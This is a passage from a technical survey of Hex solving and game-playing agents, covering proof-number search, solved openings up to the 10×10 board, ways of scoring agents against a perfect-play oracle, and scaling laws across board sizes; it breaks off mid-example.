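Later solvers used many more patterns, and the gains from each addition were smaller. In *Solving Hex* (2010), Arneson, Hayward and Henderson report that their 2009 solver had 250 patterns for inferior cells, the general term for cells that a solver can fill or ignore. For a 2010 version, they turned off one improvement at a time and solved every 8×8 opening again. The solver took 1.75 times as long without captured cells in H-search, and 1.13 times as long without the newest analysis of inferior cells.

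Fabiano and Hayward tested their new patterns on four 8×8 openings. Their preferred settings reduced the total number of positions for three of them by about 5%. On the fourth, d4, the number rose from 155,659 to 186,944, which cancelled almost all of the gain. It rose because Black has two main ways to win after White's strongest reply to d4, and a small change in pruning can affect which one the search follows. One takes about 65,000 positions to prove and the other about 240,000. Checking for the extra patterns also slowed the program down. Fabiano and Hayward expect the patterns to help more on larger boards but didn't test this.

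### Proof-number search

To prove that Black wins a position with Black to move, a solver needs one winning move. If White is to move, it has to show that Black wins after every White move. A good search therefore looks for moves that leave the opponent with few replies to refute. Proof-number search does this by keeping two numbers for each position:

- The proof number, p, is the smallest number of unsolved positions at the ends of the search tree that would all have to be Black wins to prove that Black wins here.
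- The disproof number, d, is the same for proving that White wins.

A new, unsolved position has p = 1 and d = 1. A proved win for Black has p = 0 and d = ∞, and a proved win for White has the reverse. The solver calculates the numbers for every other position from those of the positions one move later:

- If Black is to move, p = min pᵢ and d = Σ dᵢ.
- If White is to move, p = Σ pᵢ and d = min dᵢ.

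Suppose Black has three possible moves, A, B and C, which leave White with four, two and three replies. None of the resulting positions is solved. The proof numbers after A, B and C are 4, 2 and 3, and each disproof number is 1. Black's position therefore has p = 2 and d = 3, and the search tries B first. If the search finds that one of White's replies to B wins, B is refuted. Black's position then has p = 3 and d = 2, and the search moves on to C.

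The basic method keeps the whole tree in memory, which is impractical for large Hex problems. The depth-first version searches below one position until that position's numbers pass a threshold, which means another part of the tree has become more promising. It stores results in a fixed-size table, where it can overwrite old entries. The table lets the solver reuse a result when a different order of moves leads to the same position.

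Arneson and colleagues had to adapt the method to Hex. Most moves in an early Hex position leave about the same number of replies, so the proof numbers do little to separate good moves from bad ones. Their solution was to rank the moves first and search only the most promising ones. If a position has m moves that the solver hasn't yet refuted, it considers

b + ⌈f × m⌉

of them, where b and f are constants and the brackets mean rounding up. With b = 1 and f = ½, for example, the solver considers four moves out of six. When it refutes one of the four, the next move in the ranking takes its place. If any move wins, the solver can stop without looking at the rest. If the position is lost, it still has to refute every move that pruning hasn't ruled out, so a bad ranking wastes time but can't produce a wrong answer.

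Pawlewicz and Hayward then spread the search over many processor threads. To keep the threads from repeating each other's work, their program temporarily treats a position as won or lost while one thread is working on it, so the other threads search elsewhere. In their tests, 16 threads were 11.8 times as fast as one.

Proof numbers tend to underestimate the work needed. When Black has several moves, p counts only the work for the move that currently looks easiest to prove, even though that move may lose. In *Expected Work Search*, Randall, Müller and colleagues (2024) also estimate how likely each move is to fail. If a solver's first move has an 80% chance of failing and its second has a 75% chance, it will reach the third with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the estimate includes 60% of the third move's work. Their program solved the empty 8×8 board in under four minutes on modest hardware.

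This is a weak solution, because one winning opening is enough to solve the empty board. In 2010, Arneson and colleagues' solver took 155 seconds on its fastest 8×8 opening and over a day on all 64 openings together. The two programs ran on different machines and had different tasks, so these times don't show which search is faster.

### From hand-made proofs to the 10×10 board

Hein worked out the 4×4 and 5×5 boards by hand in 1942, according to Arneson and colleagues. Computers reached the 6×6 board in the 1990s, and Jack van Rijswijck solved all its openings in 2000. But people were ahead of computers on larger boards for several years.

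In 2001 Jing Yang and colleagues found a winning strategy for the 7×7 board by hand. They divided the board into local patterns that they could analyse separately and reuse. Yang eventually solved 17 of the 49 openings, with a proof that used 40 patterns and filled 12 pages. Yang's group solved an 8×8 opening in 2002, and Yang solved the centre opening on the 9×9 board in 2003.

Hayward and colleagues solved all 49 openings on the 7×7 board by computer in 2003. The easiest took about a minute and the hardest about 110 hours. By 2010 Arneson and colleagues could solve all 49 in 384 seconds, thanks to better methods and faster computers. Between those two results, Henderson, Arneson and Hayward solved every 8×8 opening in *Solving 8x8 Hex*.

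| Board | Openings solved | Who and when | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | All 49 | Hayward and colleagues, 2003 | About 615 hours in total |
| 8×8 | All 64 | Henderson and colleagues, 2009 | About 300 hours in total |
| 8×8 | All 64 again | Arneson and colleagues, 2010 | 31 hours in total |
| 9×9 | 53 of 81 | Arneson and colleagues, 2010 | 24 to 576 hours each |
| 9×9 | All 81 | Pawlewicz and Hayward, 2012 | Up to 110 days for one opening, on 24 threads |
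| 10×10 | A centre opening, f5 | Pawlewicz and Hayward, 2013 | 63 days on 24 threads |

Some openings are far harder to solve than others on the same board. The 9×9 opening a6 took Pawlewicz and Hayward's program more than 110 days, while c2 took 33 hours with the same number of threads. A solver that handles most positions quickly may still be unable to solve a few in a reasonable time.

Total times depend on the computer, so Pawlewicz and Hayward also counted how often the solver called its main search function for the centremost opening on each board:

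| Board | Calls | Increase over the previous board |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 68 | 34 times |
| 8×8 | 19,554 | 288 times |
| 9×9 | 912,352 | 47 times |
| 10×10 | 5,821,097,789 | 6,380 times |

The count was zero on boards up to 5×5 and two on 6×6. The increases are too irregular to predict the next one. The large jumps were to 8×8 and 10×10. This may be because a board with an even number of rows has no exact centre, but four ratios are too few to tell.

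In 2010 Arneson and colleagues estimated that solving a single 10×10 opening would take about 870 days, and solving all of them about 1,800 years. Solving the centre opening eventually took about 1,530 thread-days, so the estimate had the right order of magnitude if it was for a single thread.

### How many 10×10 openings are solved?

Published counts for the 10×10 board differ. Pawlewicz and Hayward announced one solved opening in 2013, Gao counts two, and Fabiano and Hayward refer to four winning openings.

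Details in Hayward's *hex etc* (2022) reconcile them. A half-turn of the board pairs up the 100 openings, so only 50 are distinct. By June 2022, researchers knew the value of four of the 50: b9 and e6 win, while the sharp corner a1 and its neighbour a2 lose.

Rotating the board by a half-turn takes b9 to i2 and e6 to f5, the centre opening solved in 2013. So there are two known winning openings if symmetric ones count once, and four if every cell counts separately. The count of one dates from when only the centre opening had been solved. Gao's count of two leaves out the openings known to lose. The other 46 openings were still unsolved in 2022, so the 10×10 board is weakly solved, but only the 9×9 board has had every opening solved.

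### Which openings win?

On every board up to 9×9, each cell on the short diagonal, which runs between the two blunt corners, is a winning opening. On the 4×4 board, these cells are the only winning openings. The 7×7 board has 27 winning openings out of 49. Hayward and colleagues noticed that, on boards up to 7×7, the first player always loses by opening along their own edges, except in a blunt corner. On the 3×3 board, for example, (1,3) and (3,1) are the only winning openings in the top and bottom rows.

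These patterns are only conjectured to hold on larger boards. In a 2023 talk, *Hex: centermost opening wins?*, Hayward proposed that every cell on the short diagonal wins on a board of any size. He also conjectured that a blunt corner barely wins, meaning that the winning strategy needs every empty cell on the board. The 3×3 proof for (1,3) fits this, because its two plans together use all eight remaining cells.

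Very little has been proved for boards of every size. When Hayward and colleagues wrote in 2004, mathematicians had shown only that the first player loses by opening in a sharp corner, or next to one along their own edge, and they knew of no opening that wins on every board size. Hayward's 2022 list of open problems still included finding a winning first move for boards of 11×11 and up.

### The obstacle at 11×11

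Gao argues that existing methods are unlikely to solve the 11×11 board without far more pruning. The number of possible games grows roughly as bᵈ, where b is the number of moves available at each turn and d is the length of the game. Pruning reduces both, but a larger board increases them by more.

A neural network could help by suggesting good moves, but Gao points out that even perfect suggestions might not be enough, because a proof has to answer every reply by the opponent and may be too large to check. Gao suggests looking for proofs that split the board into separate regions, as Yang's did, so that a solver can prove each region once instead of repeating the work for every combination of moves elsewhere.

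The later sources cited here contain no solution of the 11×11 board. In 2024, Randall and colleagues still gave 10×10 as the largest board with a solved opening, and in July 2026 Casco and colleagues wrote that explicit winning strategies were known only for relatively small boards.

Individual 11×11 positions get easier to solve as the board fills. In 2010 Arneson and colleagues estimated that their solver, given about a minute per position, could solve many 11×11 games by move 35 and most by move 45. A player or program could therefore check the later part of a game exactly, even though the value of almost every opening was unknown.

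## How is an agent scored against perfect play?

Researchers can score an agent's play with a solver that returns the true value of any position. Boige and colleagues used one on the 7×7 board to measure how accurately their agents valued positions, how often their moves turned a won position into a lost one, and how often they lost games they should have won. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

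### Value error, regret and error rate

Let V\*(s) be the true value of position s for the player about to move: +1 for a win under perfect play and −1 for a loss. V(s) is the network's estimate of it. If the agent's chosen move leads from s to s′, the opponent moves next, so the move is worth −V\*(s′) to the agent. The three measures are:

- **Value error** = average of |V\*(s) − V(s)| over a fixed set of positions
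- **Regret** = average of V\*(s) − (−V\*(s′)) over a fixed set of positions
- **Error rate** = games with a worse result than the true value of the starting position ÷ games played

In Hex, a move has a regret of 2 if it turns a win into a loss and 0 otherwise. Every move in a lost position has zero regret because the result can't get worse. Halving the average regret therefore gives the share of test positions in which the agent gave up a win.

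On the 3×3 board, for example, value error and regret can rank two networks differently. Five of Black's nine openings win and four lose. Suppose each network estimates the value, for White, of the nine positions after Black's first move, and Black plays the opening with the lowest estimate.

| | After the 5 winning openings | After 3 of the losing openings | After the losing opening (1,1) | Value error | Regret on the empty board |
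|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value for White | −1 | +1 | +1 | | |
| Network A | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Network B | −0.9 | +0.9 | −1 | 0.31 | 2 |

Network A rates every position 0.5 too high. Its value error is large, but a constant bias doesn't change the order of the moves, so Black picks a winning opening. Boige and colleagues say they also measure regret because of this kind of bias. Network B is almost exactly right about eight positions and completely wrong about one. It has the smaller value error, but Black opens in the corner and loses.

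Regret can also understate how often an agent loses, because it scores each move separately. If an agent gives up a win on 1% of its moves, it will lose about 18% of the games it should win (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming it has to make 20 moves per game against a perfect opponent and its mistakes are independent.

The error rate reflects this accumulation, but it doesn't identify the losing move. It also depends on the starting positions, because an agent that starts from a lost position cannot do worse than the true value. Half of a balanced set of openings can therefore never produce an error, so the highest possible error rate on such a set is 50%.

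### What a weak oracle cannot see

The oracle for these Hex tests was MoHex's solver. It is a weak oracle, meaning that it reports a win or a loss but not how many moves remain. An agent therefore gets the same score for any winning move, whether or not that move ends the game at once. Lovering and colleagues saw their agent choose a bridge when it could have won immediately.

The oracle's behaviour in lost positions matters more, because an agent can only make an error in a game it starts from a winning position, and the oracle starts those games from a losing one. When every move loses, the oracle cannot rank them, so it plays arbitrarily. Until the agent makes an error, the oracle's moves may therefore be pointless.

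The error rate measured in full games could be too low. Boige and colleagues describe full games as a stricter test than regret because a perfect opponent exploits every mistake that matters. But the weak oracle does nothing to provoke those mistakes, and an agent might keep a winning position against arbitrary moves but lose it against an opponent that makes winning difficult.

A strong oracle, which also knows the distance to the end of the game, can at least delay its defeat and give the agent more chances to make a mistake. The Connect Four solver in the same study does this. But the longest defence isn't necessarily the hardest for an agent to beat.

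### Value learning against AlphaZero on the 7×7 board

Boige and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent needs tree search to learn good values. They compared AlphaZero with a much simpler method, approximate value iteration, which works as follows:

1. The agent plays against itself. In each position it tries every legal move and asks the network to value the result.
2. It records the value of the best move as the target for that position: y(s) = max [−V(s′)] over all legal moves, with +1 for a move that wins the game.
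3. It usually plays the best move, but 30% of the time it plays a random one, so that it sees a wider range of positions.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between V(s) and y(s), and the cycle repeats.

The network learns from its own estimates, so an error in one position can spread to others. This kind of learning can become unstable, but it stayed stable in all 20 training runs. One possible reason is that the value changes sign at every move, so an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other and the errors may partly cancel. The study didn't test this explanation.

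AlphaZero learns its values from the final results of its games. If an agent reaches a won position and later blunders, AlphaZero records that position as a loss. Value learning avoids this problem because its target is based on the next move the agent rates highest, even if the agent then plays a random one.

| | Value learning | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the value of a position | Best estimate one move ahead | Final result of the game |
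| How it chooses a move in tests | Looks one move ahead | Tree search with 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 simulations |
| Network evaluations per move | At most 49 | Up to 512 |
| Training runs | 20 | 5 for each number of simulations |
| Approximate training time per run | 20 hours | 20 hours to 4 days |

The two methods used the same basic network, a plain feed-forward one with no built-in information about which cells are neighbours. They also trained on the same number of positions, with 2.4 million updates each. The training times come from a mixture of machines, so they are only a rough guide to how much computation each method needs.

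The researchers measured value error and regret on 445 positions from games of uniformly random moves. Full games started from 128 openings with one stone of each colour already on the board, of which the solver rated 64 as won and 64 as lost.

More simulations improved AlphaZero's values, but value learning had a lower value error at every number of simulations, even 512, and the gap grew during training. Value learning also had lower regret and a lower error rate than every version of AlphaZero.

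The agents then played each other, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Value learning averaged 0.38 ± 0.09 against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, which means it won about 69% of the games. AlphaZero did slightly better in the same match on Connect Four, where value learning averaged −0.09 ± 0.04.

The Hex score contains more information than a win rate usually does. The agents played every opening twice and switched sides, so each had the theoretically won side once. Let e be the share of those won games that an agent went on to lose. Then

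score = e(AlphaZero) − e(value learning).

Two perfect players would score 0. Since e(value learning) cannot be negative, a score of 0.38 means that AlphaZero lost at least 38% of the games it started from a winning position.

In another experiment, Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's policy and search but replaced its value estimates with those from value learning. The error rate on Hex fell at every number of simulations they tested. AlphaZero's weakness therefore lay at least partly in its value estimates, and its search benefited from better ones. They conclude that search may matter more for choosing moves than for learning values, but they don't claim that it is unnecessary.

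### How strong was the AlphaZero baseline?

An agent that loses 38% of the 7×7 games it could have won is far from perfect play. Jones trained AlphaZero agents on the larger 9×9 board that performed about as well as MoHex, and the fastest took around three hours to train on one graphics card. A feed-forward network with two layers of 512 neurons was enough, even though it has no built-in knowledge of the board. The lack of such knowledge therefore can't fully explain the poor result on 7×7.

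The settings may be part of the reason. A constant in AlphaZero's search controls how much it explores moves that the policy favours but the search has seldom tried. Boige and colleagues tested values of 1, 2 and 3 and chose 3, so a value outside that range might have worked better. Jones found that about 1/16 worked best, but with a modified form of search, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Boige and colleagues also chose the highest of the three random-move rates they tried for value learning.

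They checked their AlphaZero against an independently written version on Connect Four, where the two performed similarly, but they made no such check on Hex. The Hex result is good evidence that value learning beat this implementation with this amount of training, but much weaker evidence that it would beat a well-tuned AlphaZero.

The saving in computation also depends on how many simulations AlphaZero runs. Looking one move ahead takes up to 49 evaluations on an empty 7×7 board, and fewer as the board fills. That is less than a tenth of what AlphaZero uses with 512 simulations, but more than it uses with 32.

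### Why the choice of test positions matters

Random play produces positions that competent players would rarely reach, and many of them may be easy. Even ordinary positions can be easy, though. In *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero*, Daliri (2022) collected 10,547 positions from 8×8 games between a trained agent and MoHex, and used MoHex's solver to check every legal move. The player to move was winning in about half of the positions. Those positions had an average of 19 winning moves, and the whole collection had an average of 47 legal moves, so a player choosing at random from a winning position would have kept the win roughly two times in five.

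Daliri therefore built a harder test from 500 positions in the 8×8 games, each with only two to four winning moves, favouring positions that took the solver longest. An agent's score was the share of positions in which it chose a winning move. Every position was a win for the player to move, so this score equals 1 minus half the regret. No 8×8 agent scored above 76%, although some 6×6 agents scored 100% on an easier 6×6 set.

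The 445 random positions on the 7×7 board were not filtered in this way. They may also have favoured value learning, which made 30% of its training moves at random and so probably trained on more positions of this kind. Boige and colleagues added a second set of positions from near-perfect play for Connect Four, but not for Hex, because solving Hex positions took too long. Their confidence intervals for Hex account for differences between training runs but not for the random choice of the 445 positions.

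Variety in training can make a large difference by itself. Daliri trained two 8×8 agents with the same settings, except that one began each training game with a random first move. At their best, the agent with random first moves found a winning move in 73% of the positions with Black to play and 76% of those with White to play, compared with 48% and 52% for the other agent. AlphaZero tends to practise against the moves it already prefers, so it may not learn how to exploit bad ones. Some of value learning's advantage on the 7×7 board could therefore have come from its random moves rather than from how it learned values. Training an AlphaZero agent on equally varied games would help test this.

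### Is MoHex a perfect player?

MoHex can choose a move with its solver, which proves which moves win, or with its tree search, which estimates which moves are best. Whether it plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, as both Jones and Lovering et al. state, therefore depends on how the user sets it up.

According to Daliri, the solver is off by default. If the user turns it on, it runs alongside the tree search until the time for the move is up. If the solver has finished by then, MoHex plays the proven winning move. Otherwise it plays the move the tree search selected, which may lose. *Mohex Wins 2015 Hex 11×11 and Hex 13×13 Tournaments* describes a similar arrangement on a 24-core machine, with four cores reserved for the solver, and notes that play is perfect only if the solver finishes in time.

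MoHex often solves positions on small boards. Daliri reports that it solves the 6×6 board perfectly and the 8×8 board "near-perfectly", but that an 8×8 position can take more than half an hour on a single processor. Some 9×9 openings took days or months to solve, so MoHex could not solve every early position within a game's normal time limit.

The tree search makes mistakes without the solver. Huang, Arneson and colleagues (2013), in *MoHex 2.0*, introduced the version that Daliri used and called it "still far from perfect". In an 11×11 position they give, MoHex 2.0 failed to find the winning move, which connects a white stone indirectly to the edge. A move that connects the stone directly loses. The program's search played random games without checking whether a player was one move from completing a connection. Much of its strength came from a separate search for virtual connections, which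 let it punish opponents who played outside the must-play region.

Huang and colleagues ran their tests on 11×11 and 13×13 boards with the solver off, so we can't tell from their results how often MoHex errs on 9×9. However, the results show that naming MoHex as the opponent isn't enough to establish that it played perfectly. A researcher also needs to report the time per move, the number of processors and whether the solver was on. Jones's paper gives none of these for its matches against MoHex.

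Using the solver to value individual positions, as in the 7×7 study, avoids this problem because a finished proof doesn't depend on a time limit. MoHex has a command that lists winning moves, but Daliri found that the list can be incomplete. Marking every unlisted move as a mistake would therefore penalise an agent for some correct moves. Daliri instead made each legal move in turn and solved the resulting position.

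As an opponent, MoHex's solver punishes every mistake but plays arbitrarily when its position is lost. MoHex's tree search may miss a win, but it still looks for promising moves in a lost position, so it may be harder to beat from there.

### Checking a player without an oracle

Black moves first and, without the swap rule, can always win, so an agent that loses as Black must have made a mistake. This check doesn't depend on MoHex or on how well the opponent played. It also applies to MoHex, which isn't playing perfectly if it loses as Black to an agent playing White.

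Lovering and colleagues report that their main agent won 92.2% of its games as Black against MoHex on the 9×9 board, with no swap rule. Two of the other three agents they studied had the same win rate, and the third won 77%. The main agent could have won the 7.8% of games it lost, so it made a mistake in each.

The agent made a mistake in at least 7.8% of games, since every loss contains one. If MoHex played perfectly, any mistake would have lost the agent the game, and the share would be exactly 7.8%. If MoHex made mistakes, the agent may also have made some in games it won.

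The paper doesn't give the number of games, but 59 wins out of 64 is 92.2%. That would fit the matches Jones ran, in which agents played MoHex 128 times and switched colours between games. If the 64 games were independent, the agent's long-run loss rate as Black could plausibly be from about 3% to 17%.

Combining the two colours makes these losses easy to miss. Against a perfect opponent, an agent with 59 wins as Black would have none as White, so it would score 59 out of 128, or 46.1%. A perfect agent would score 50%, which is only about 27 Elo points higher. The 90% credible interval around 46.1% would run from roughly 39% to 53%, so the combined score would not distinguish the agent from a perfect one, even though its five losses as Black would prove that it wasn't perfect.

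A perfect record as Black would be less conclusive, because the opponent might have missed chances to win or the same game might have occurred many times. When Daliri's best 6×6 agent played 500 games as Black against MoHex, only 36 were distinct, even with random openings.

Researchers can also use the solved openings on the 9×9 board to check White's play. If a game starts from an opening that loses for Black and White fails to win, White has made a mistake.

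A researcher can find the losing move in a game the agent lost as Black by first solving a position from the middle of the game. If Black is still winning there, a mistake comes later, and if not, one came earlier. Repeating this on the half that contains the mistake narrows the search to a single move. Black makes at most 41 moves in a 9×9 game, so six solved positions are enough. Positions late in the game should be quick to solve, but an early one could take days. The first move needs no solving because its value is already known.

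## Do results on small boards predict results on larger ones?

Researchers have solved every opening only on boards up to 9×9, while people usually play on 11×11 or larger, so results from the solved boards are more useful if they carry over to bigger ones. Hex is well suited to testing this because adding a row and a column makes the game harder without changing the rules, and the same training program can run on every size.

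In 2021, Jones used this property to look for a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from training resources. Researchers had already used small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. Jones wanted to know whether results on small versions of a problem could also predict results on larger ones.

### Putting perfect play at zero

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each snapshot played 1,024 games against every other snapshot for the same board size, for a total of about 700 million games. Training took about 500 hours on graphics cards, and the games took another 100.

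Elo ratings are only relative, so Jones set the zero point by having the top agents play MoHex and treating MoHex's play as perfect. Whether that assumption holds depends on MoHex's settings. Two perfect players who switch colours between games each win as Black and lose as White, so an agent that wins half its games against a perfect player is rated zero. Weaker agents have negative ratings.

The best agents roughly split their 128 games with MoHex. For that many games, the 90% interval around an even score is about 50 Elo either way, which is small compared with the roughly 2,000 Elo between random and perfect play on the 9×9 board. An error in the zero point would also shift every rating on a board by the same amount, so it wouldn't change how quickly ratings rise with training.

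### The fitted model

Each agent's rating followed an S-shaped curve during training. It stayed near the level of random play, then climbed, then levelled off. For each amount of compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, Jones took the best rating that any snapshot had reached. This gave one frontier per board, and a single model with five fitted numbers described all seven. For an n×n board and training compute C, it is:

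- floor = 570 − 270n
- incline = 510 log₁₀ C − 430n − 4400
- Elo = incline, but never below the floor or above 0

The lowest rating is that of random play, and zero is perfect play. Between the two, ten times as much compute adds 510 Elo, which Jones rounds to 500. In this range, each step up in board size lowers the rating reached with a given amount of compute by 430 Elo, and making up that loss takes about 7 times as much compute (10^(430/510)).

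Some figures in Jones's text don't match these fitted numbers. In the text, the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo with each board size, but in the model it grows by 270. The compute needed to improve on random play grows fourfold with each size in the text and about twofold in the model. The model's numbers seem more reliable, because they put random play on 9×9 at −1,860, close to the 2,000 Elo gap that Jones mentions elsewhere.

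Setting the incline to zero with n = 8 gives log₁₀ C = (430 × 8 + 4400)/510 = 15.37, so the model predicts that perfect play on the 8×8 board needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. With the same compute, it predicts a rating of −430 for a 9×9 agent.

An agent rated −430 should score about 8% against a perfect player. It can't win as White, so it wins about 16% of its games as Black, even though Black can always win with perfect play. Perfect play on 9×9 would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, seven times the original budget.

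A factor of seven is small compared with the growth in the work Pawlewicz and Hayward's solver needed for the centre opening on the same boards. If Jones's trend continues, agents may play perfectly on boards that are still too large for anyone to prove it.

### Training more or searching more

AlphaZero can also use compute to search while it plays. In a separate experiment on the 9×9 board, Jones varied the number of simulations per move from 1 to 512, instead of using the usual 64. He found that with ten times as much training compute, AlphaZero could reach the same rating using about one-fifteenth of the search compute, down to a minimum of a single node.

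Suppose an agent needs 300 simulations per move to reach a certain rating. With ten times as much training, a network of the same size should need only about 20. Training happens once but search runs at every move, so whether more training or more search is better depends on how many games the agent will play.

Jones was surprised that search could replace so much training. Jones suggests this is because a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions an agent might meet. Because search can replace training, two agents can have the same rating even if one has a much weaker network, as long as that agent searches more.

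### How good were the forecasts?

Jones tested whether small boards predict larger ones by refitting the model using only boards up to a certain size and comparing its predictions with the frontiers on the larger boards. The error was small even with few boards and shrank roughly exponentially as Jones added more.

This is good evidence of a regular pattern between 3×3 and 9×9, but Jones had already collected the data used to test it. Jones also tried several forms for the model before choosing one. If the larger boards influenced that choice, the forecasts depended partly on the results they were meant to predict. The study did not test boards larger than 9×9, where the zero point would also be hard to set without a perfect opponent.

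All the agents used fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. Other designs might need a different amount of compute or improve by a different amount when compute increases.

The ratings also assume that strength is transitive. Jones checked this by having each agent play 64,000 games against the same top agent, which avoids comparing agents through a chain of other opponents. The new frontiers were noisier but had a similar shape. The noise was worst for the weakest agents, because a random player may not win even one of 64,000 games against a strong one.

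*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) lists Jones among earlier researchers who didn't validate their predictions. That overlooks the boards Jones held out, but Jones didn't make a forecast and then train a larger agent to check it. Zheng and colleagues ran that kind of test in two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They gave agents Elo ratings by comparing their scores on the same levels. Ratings from small training runs predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute, but average scores did not extrapolate well.

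Their study supports using Elo for forecasts, but it didn't vary the size of the game. Their forecasts were accurate, but they also found a range of compute in Craftax over which the best network size fell as compute rose, and they argue that scaling laws won't exist for every environment.

### Is there a universal rate of improvement?

Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two-thirds of the time, and compared this with a simple game. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other m, each of the n + m draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). A player with twice as many draws as its opponent therefore wins two-thirds of the time. Jones suggested that perhaps a Hex agent has a pool of strategies proportional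 to its compute, and the player who finds the better strategy wins.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) proved the corresponding result for Elo in *When Agents Slow Down*, a study of how language-model agents use extra compute. Keeping the best of n independent attempts gains exactly 400 Elo for each tenfold increase in n, whatever the distribution of scores. Jones's Hex agents gained 510 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins 71% of games, and one with ten times as much has odds of about 19 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 in the random-number game. The match is therefore only approximate, and Jones called it serendipity.

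Results from other games make a universal rate less likely. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They pointed out that a straight line on an Elo graph means that playing strength follows a power law:

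strength ∝ Cᵅ, where α = (Elo gained per tenfold increase in compute)/400

They found α = 0.55 for both games, or 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, and estimated α at about 1.3 from Jones's Hex data. Strength also grew with the number of parameters, with exponents of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago when the agents had plenty of training. The ratio of the exponents, 0.55/0.88, implies that the best network size grows as C^0.62, where C is compute, so an agent with ten times the compute should have about four times as many parameters. The agents they trained fitted this prediction well.

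Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex gives a steeper slope. They suggest that the cause may be a difference between the games, or that Jones varied both the depth and the width of the networks while they varied only the width. Tuning could also contribute, since Jones adapted the algorithm for small boards, while Neumann and Gros mostly kept the default settings of a public program. They warn that other settings could change their exponents. The shared program may therefore partly explain why the results for Connect Four and Pentago match so closely.

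As in Hex, the gains in Connect Four stopped near perfect play, with agents coming within 10 Elo of an exact solver. But a network's average value error on positions labelled by the solver was a poor guide to how its playing strength would grow with size. Researchers forecasting results on a larger Hex board therefore can't assume that value error and playing strength will follow the same trend.

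### Why strength grows smoothly, and when it stops

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) looked for the cause of these power laws in the positions that agents meet during training. Zipf's law, best known from word counts, holds when the frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to 1/nᵅ. They found that positions in AlphaZero's games of Connect Four and Pentago follow this law, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. This is largely because many games share the same early positions, then branch into more possibilities with each move. Even random play produces a similar pattern.

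According to one theory of scaling in language models, networks learn common tasks first, and larger networks also learn rarer ones. AlphaZero partly fits this theory. Its value estimates for Connect Four were most accurate in the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and take a solver longest to evaluate. When Neumann and Gros changed how randomly agents chose moves, the distribution of positions changed, and so did the way strength grew with network size. But they had no complete theory linking the frequency of positions to Elo.

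They also found that in Checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Pieces leave the board in both games, which means many different matches end in the same few positions. The largest Oware networks valued these late positions better than smaller networks did, but valued early positions worse. This hurt their play, because search can easily handle a nearly finished game but needs good guidance at the start. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in Checkers, where late positions become common more gradually.

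Hex stones never leave the board, so by this account Hex should behave more like Connect Four than like Oware. But nobody in that study trained a Hex agent. Jones's frontiers can't settle the question either, because they show only the best agent at each level of compute, and a larger network that played worse than a smaller one would not appear on them.

### When a small board picks the wrong winner

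Even if every method improves smoothly, the best method on a small board may not be the best on a large one. Cazenave (2025), in *Monte Carlo Permutation Search*, compared two search methods that learn from random games and use no neural network. The older method is called GRAVE. The new one, MCPS, also collects statistics from random games that contain the same moves in a different order. This suits Hex, where the order of moves doesn't affect the final position. The methods had equal thinking time and played 800 games at each setting:

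| Board | MCPS win rate, from 0.25 to 2 seconds per move |
|---|---|
| 5×5 | 43–49% |
| 7×7 | 49–60% |
| 9×9 | 64–71% |
| 11×11 | 68–76% |

On the 5×5 board, random games last only about four moves, so the time MCPS spends on its extra records outweighs their benefit. It plays about 85% as many random games per second as GRAVE. On larger boards the benefit outweighs the time, and MCPS wins clearly on 9×9. A researcher who tested only on 5×5 would have rejected it.

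Methods can also fail abruptly as the board grows. *General Board Game Playing for Education and Research* (2019) reports that a general-purpose Monte Carlo tree search played Hex well up to 5×5 but not on larger boards. A learning agent with hand-designed features succeeded on 3×3 but failed on 4×4 and larger boards. Another agent, which generated its own features, worked up to 7×7, but the researchers couldn't get it to work on 8×8. Boige and colleagues compared value learning to AlphaZero only on 7×7, so their ranking may not hold at other sizes.

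Jones trained new agents for each board size. In *From Images to Connections*, Keller, Blüml and colleagues (2023) instead trained three networks on 11×11 and had them play on boards from 8×8 to 15×15. Two were convolutional networks, which process the board as a grid, a small neighbourhood at a time. The third was a graph network, which receives a list of the empty cells and the connections between them.

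U-Net, a general convolutional design, played well only on the board size it was trained on. The other convolutional network, which Gao and colleagues designed for Hex boards of any size, transferred much better to other sizes, though it weakened on boards much larger than 11×11. The graph network also transferred well.

Keller and colleagues then set 72 puzzles on boards from 8×8 to 25×25, in which the right move depended on the colour of a distant cell. The graph network made one mistake, the Hex-specific convolutional network made 31, and U-Net made 36. In full games, however, the Hex-specific network beat the graph network on most board sizes, which Keller and colleagues attribute to its better handling of local patterns.

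## What can be checked on boards too large to solve?

It is sometimes possible to prove that a move is a mistake on a board that nobody has solved. A proof about a few stones and the empty cells between them holds on a board of any size, and a handful of such proofs can be enough to show who is winning.

### A losing move on the 11×11 board

Suppose Black has stones at (2,8), (4,7), (6,6), (8,5) and (10,4), and White has stones at (9,1), (8,3), (6,8) and (5,10). Each black stone has a bridge to the next. The first reaches the top through (1,8) or (1,9), and the last reaches the bottom through (11,3) or (11,4). No two of these links share a cell, so Black wins whoever moves next.

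White plays (7,5), which intrudes on the bridge between (6,6) and (8,5).

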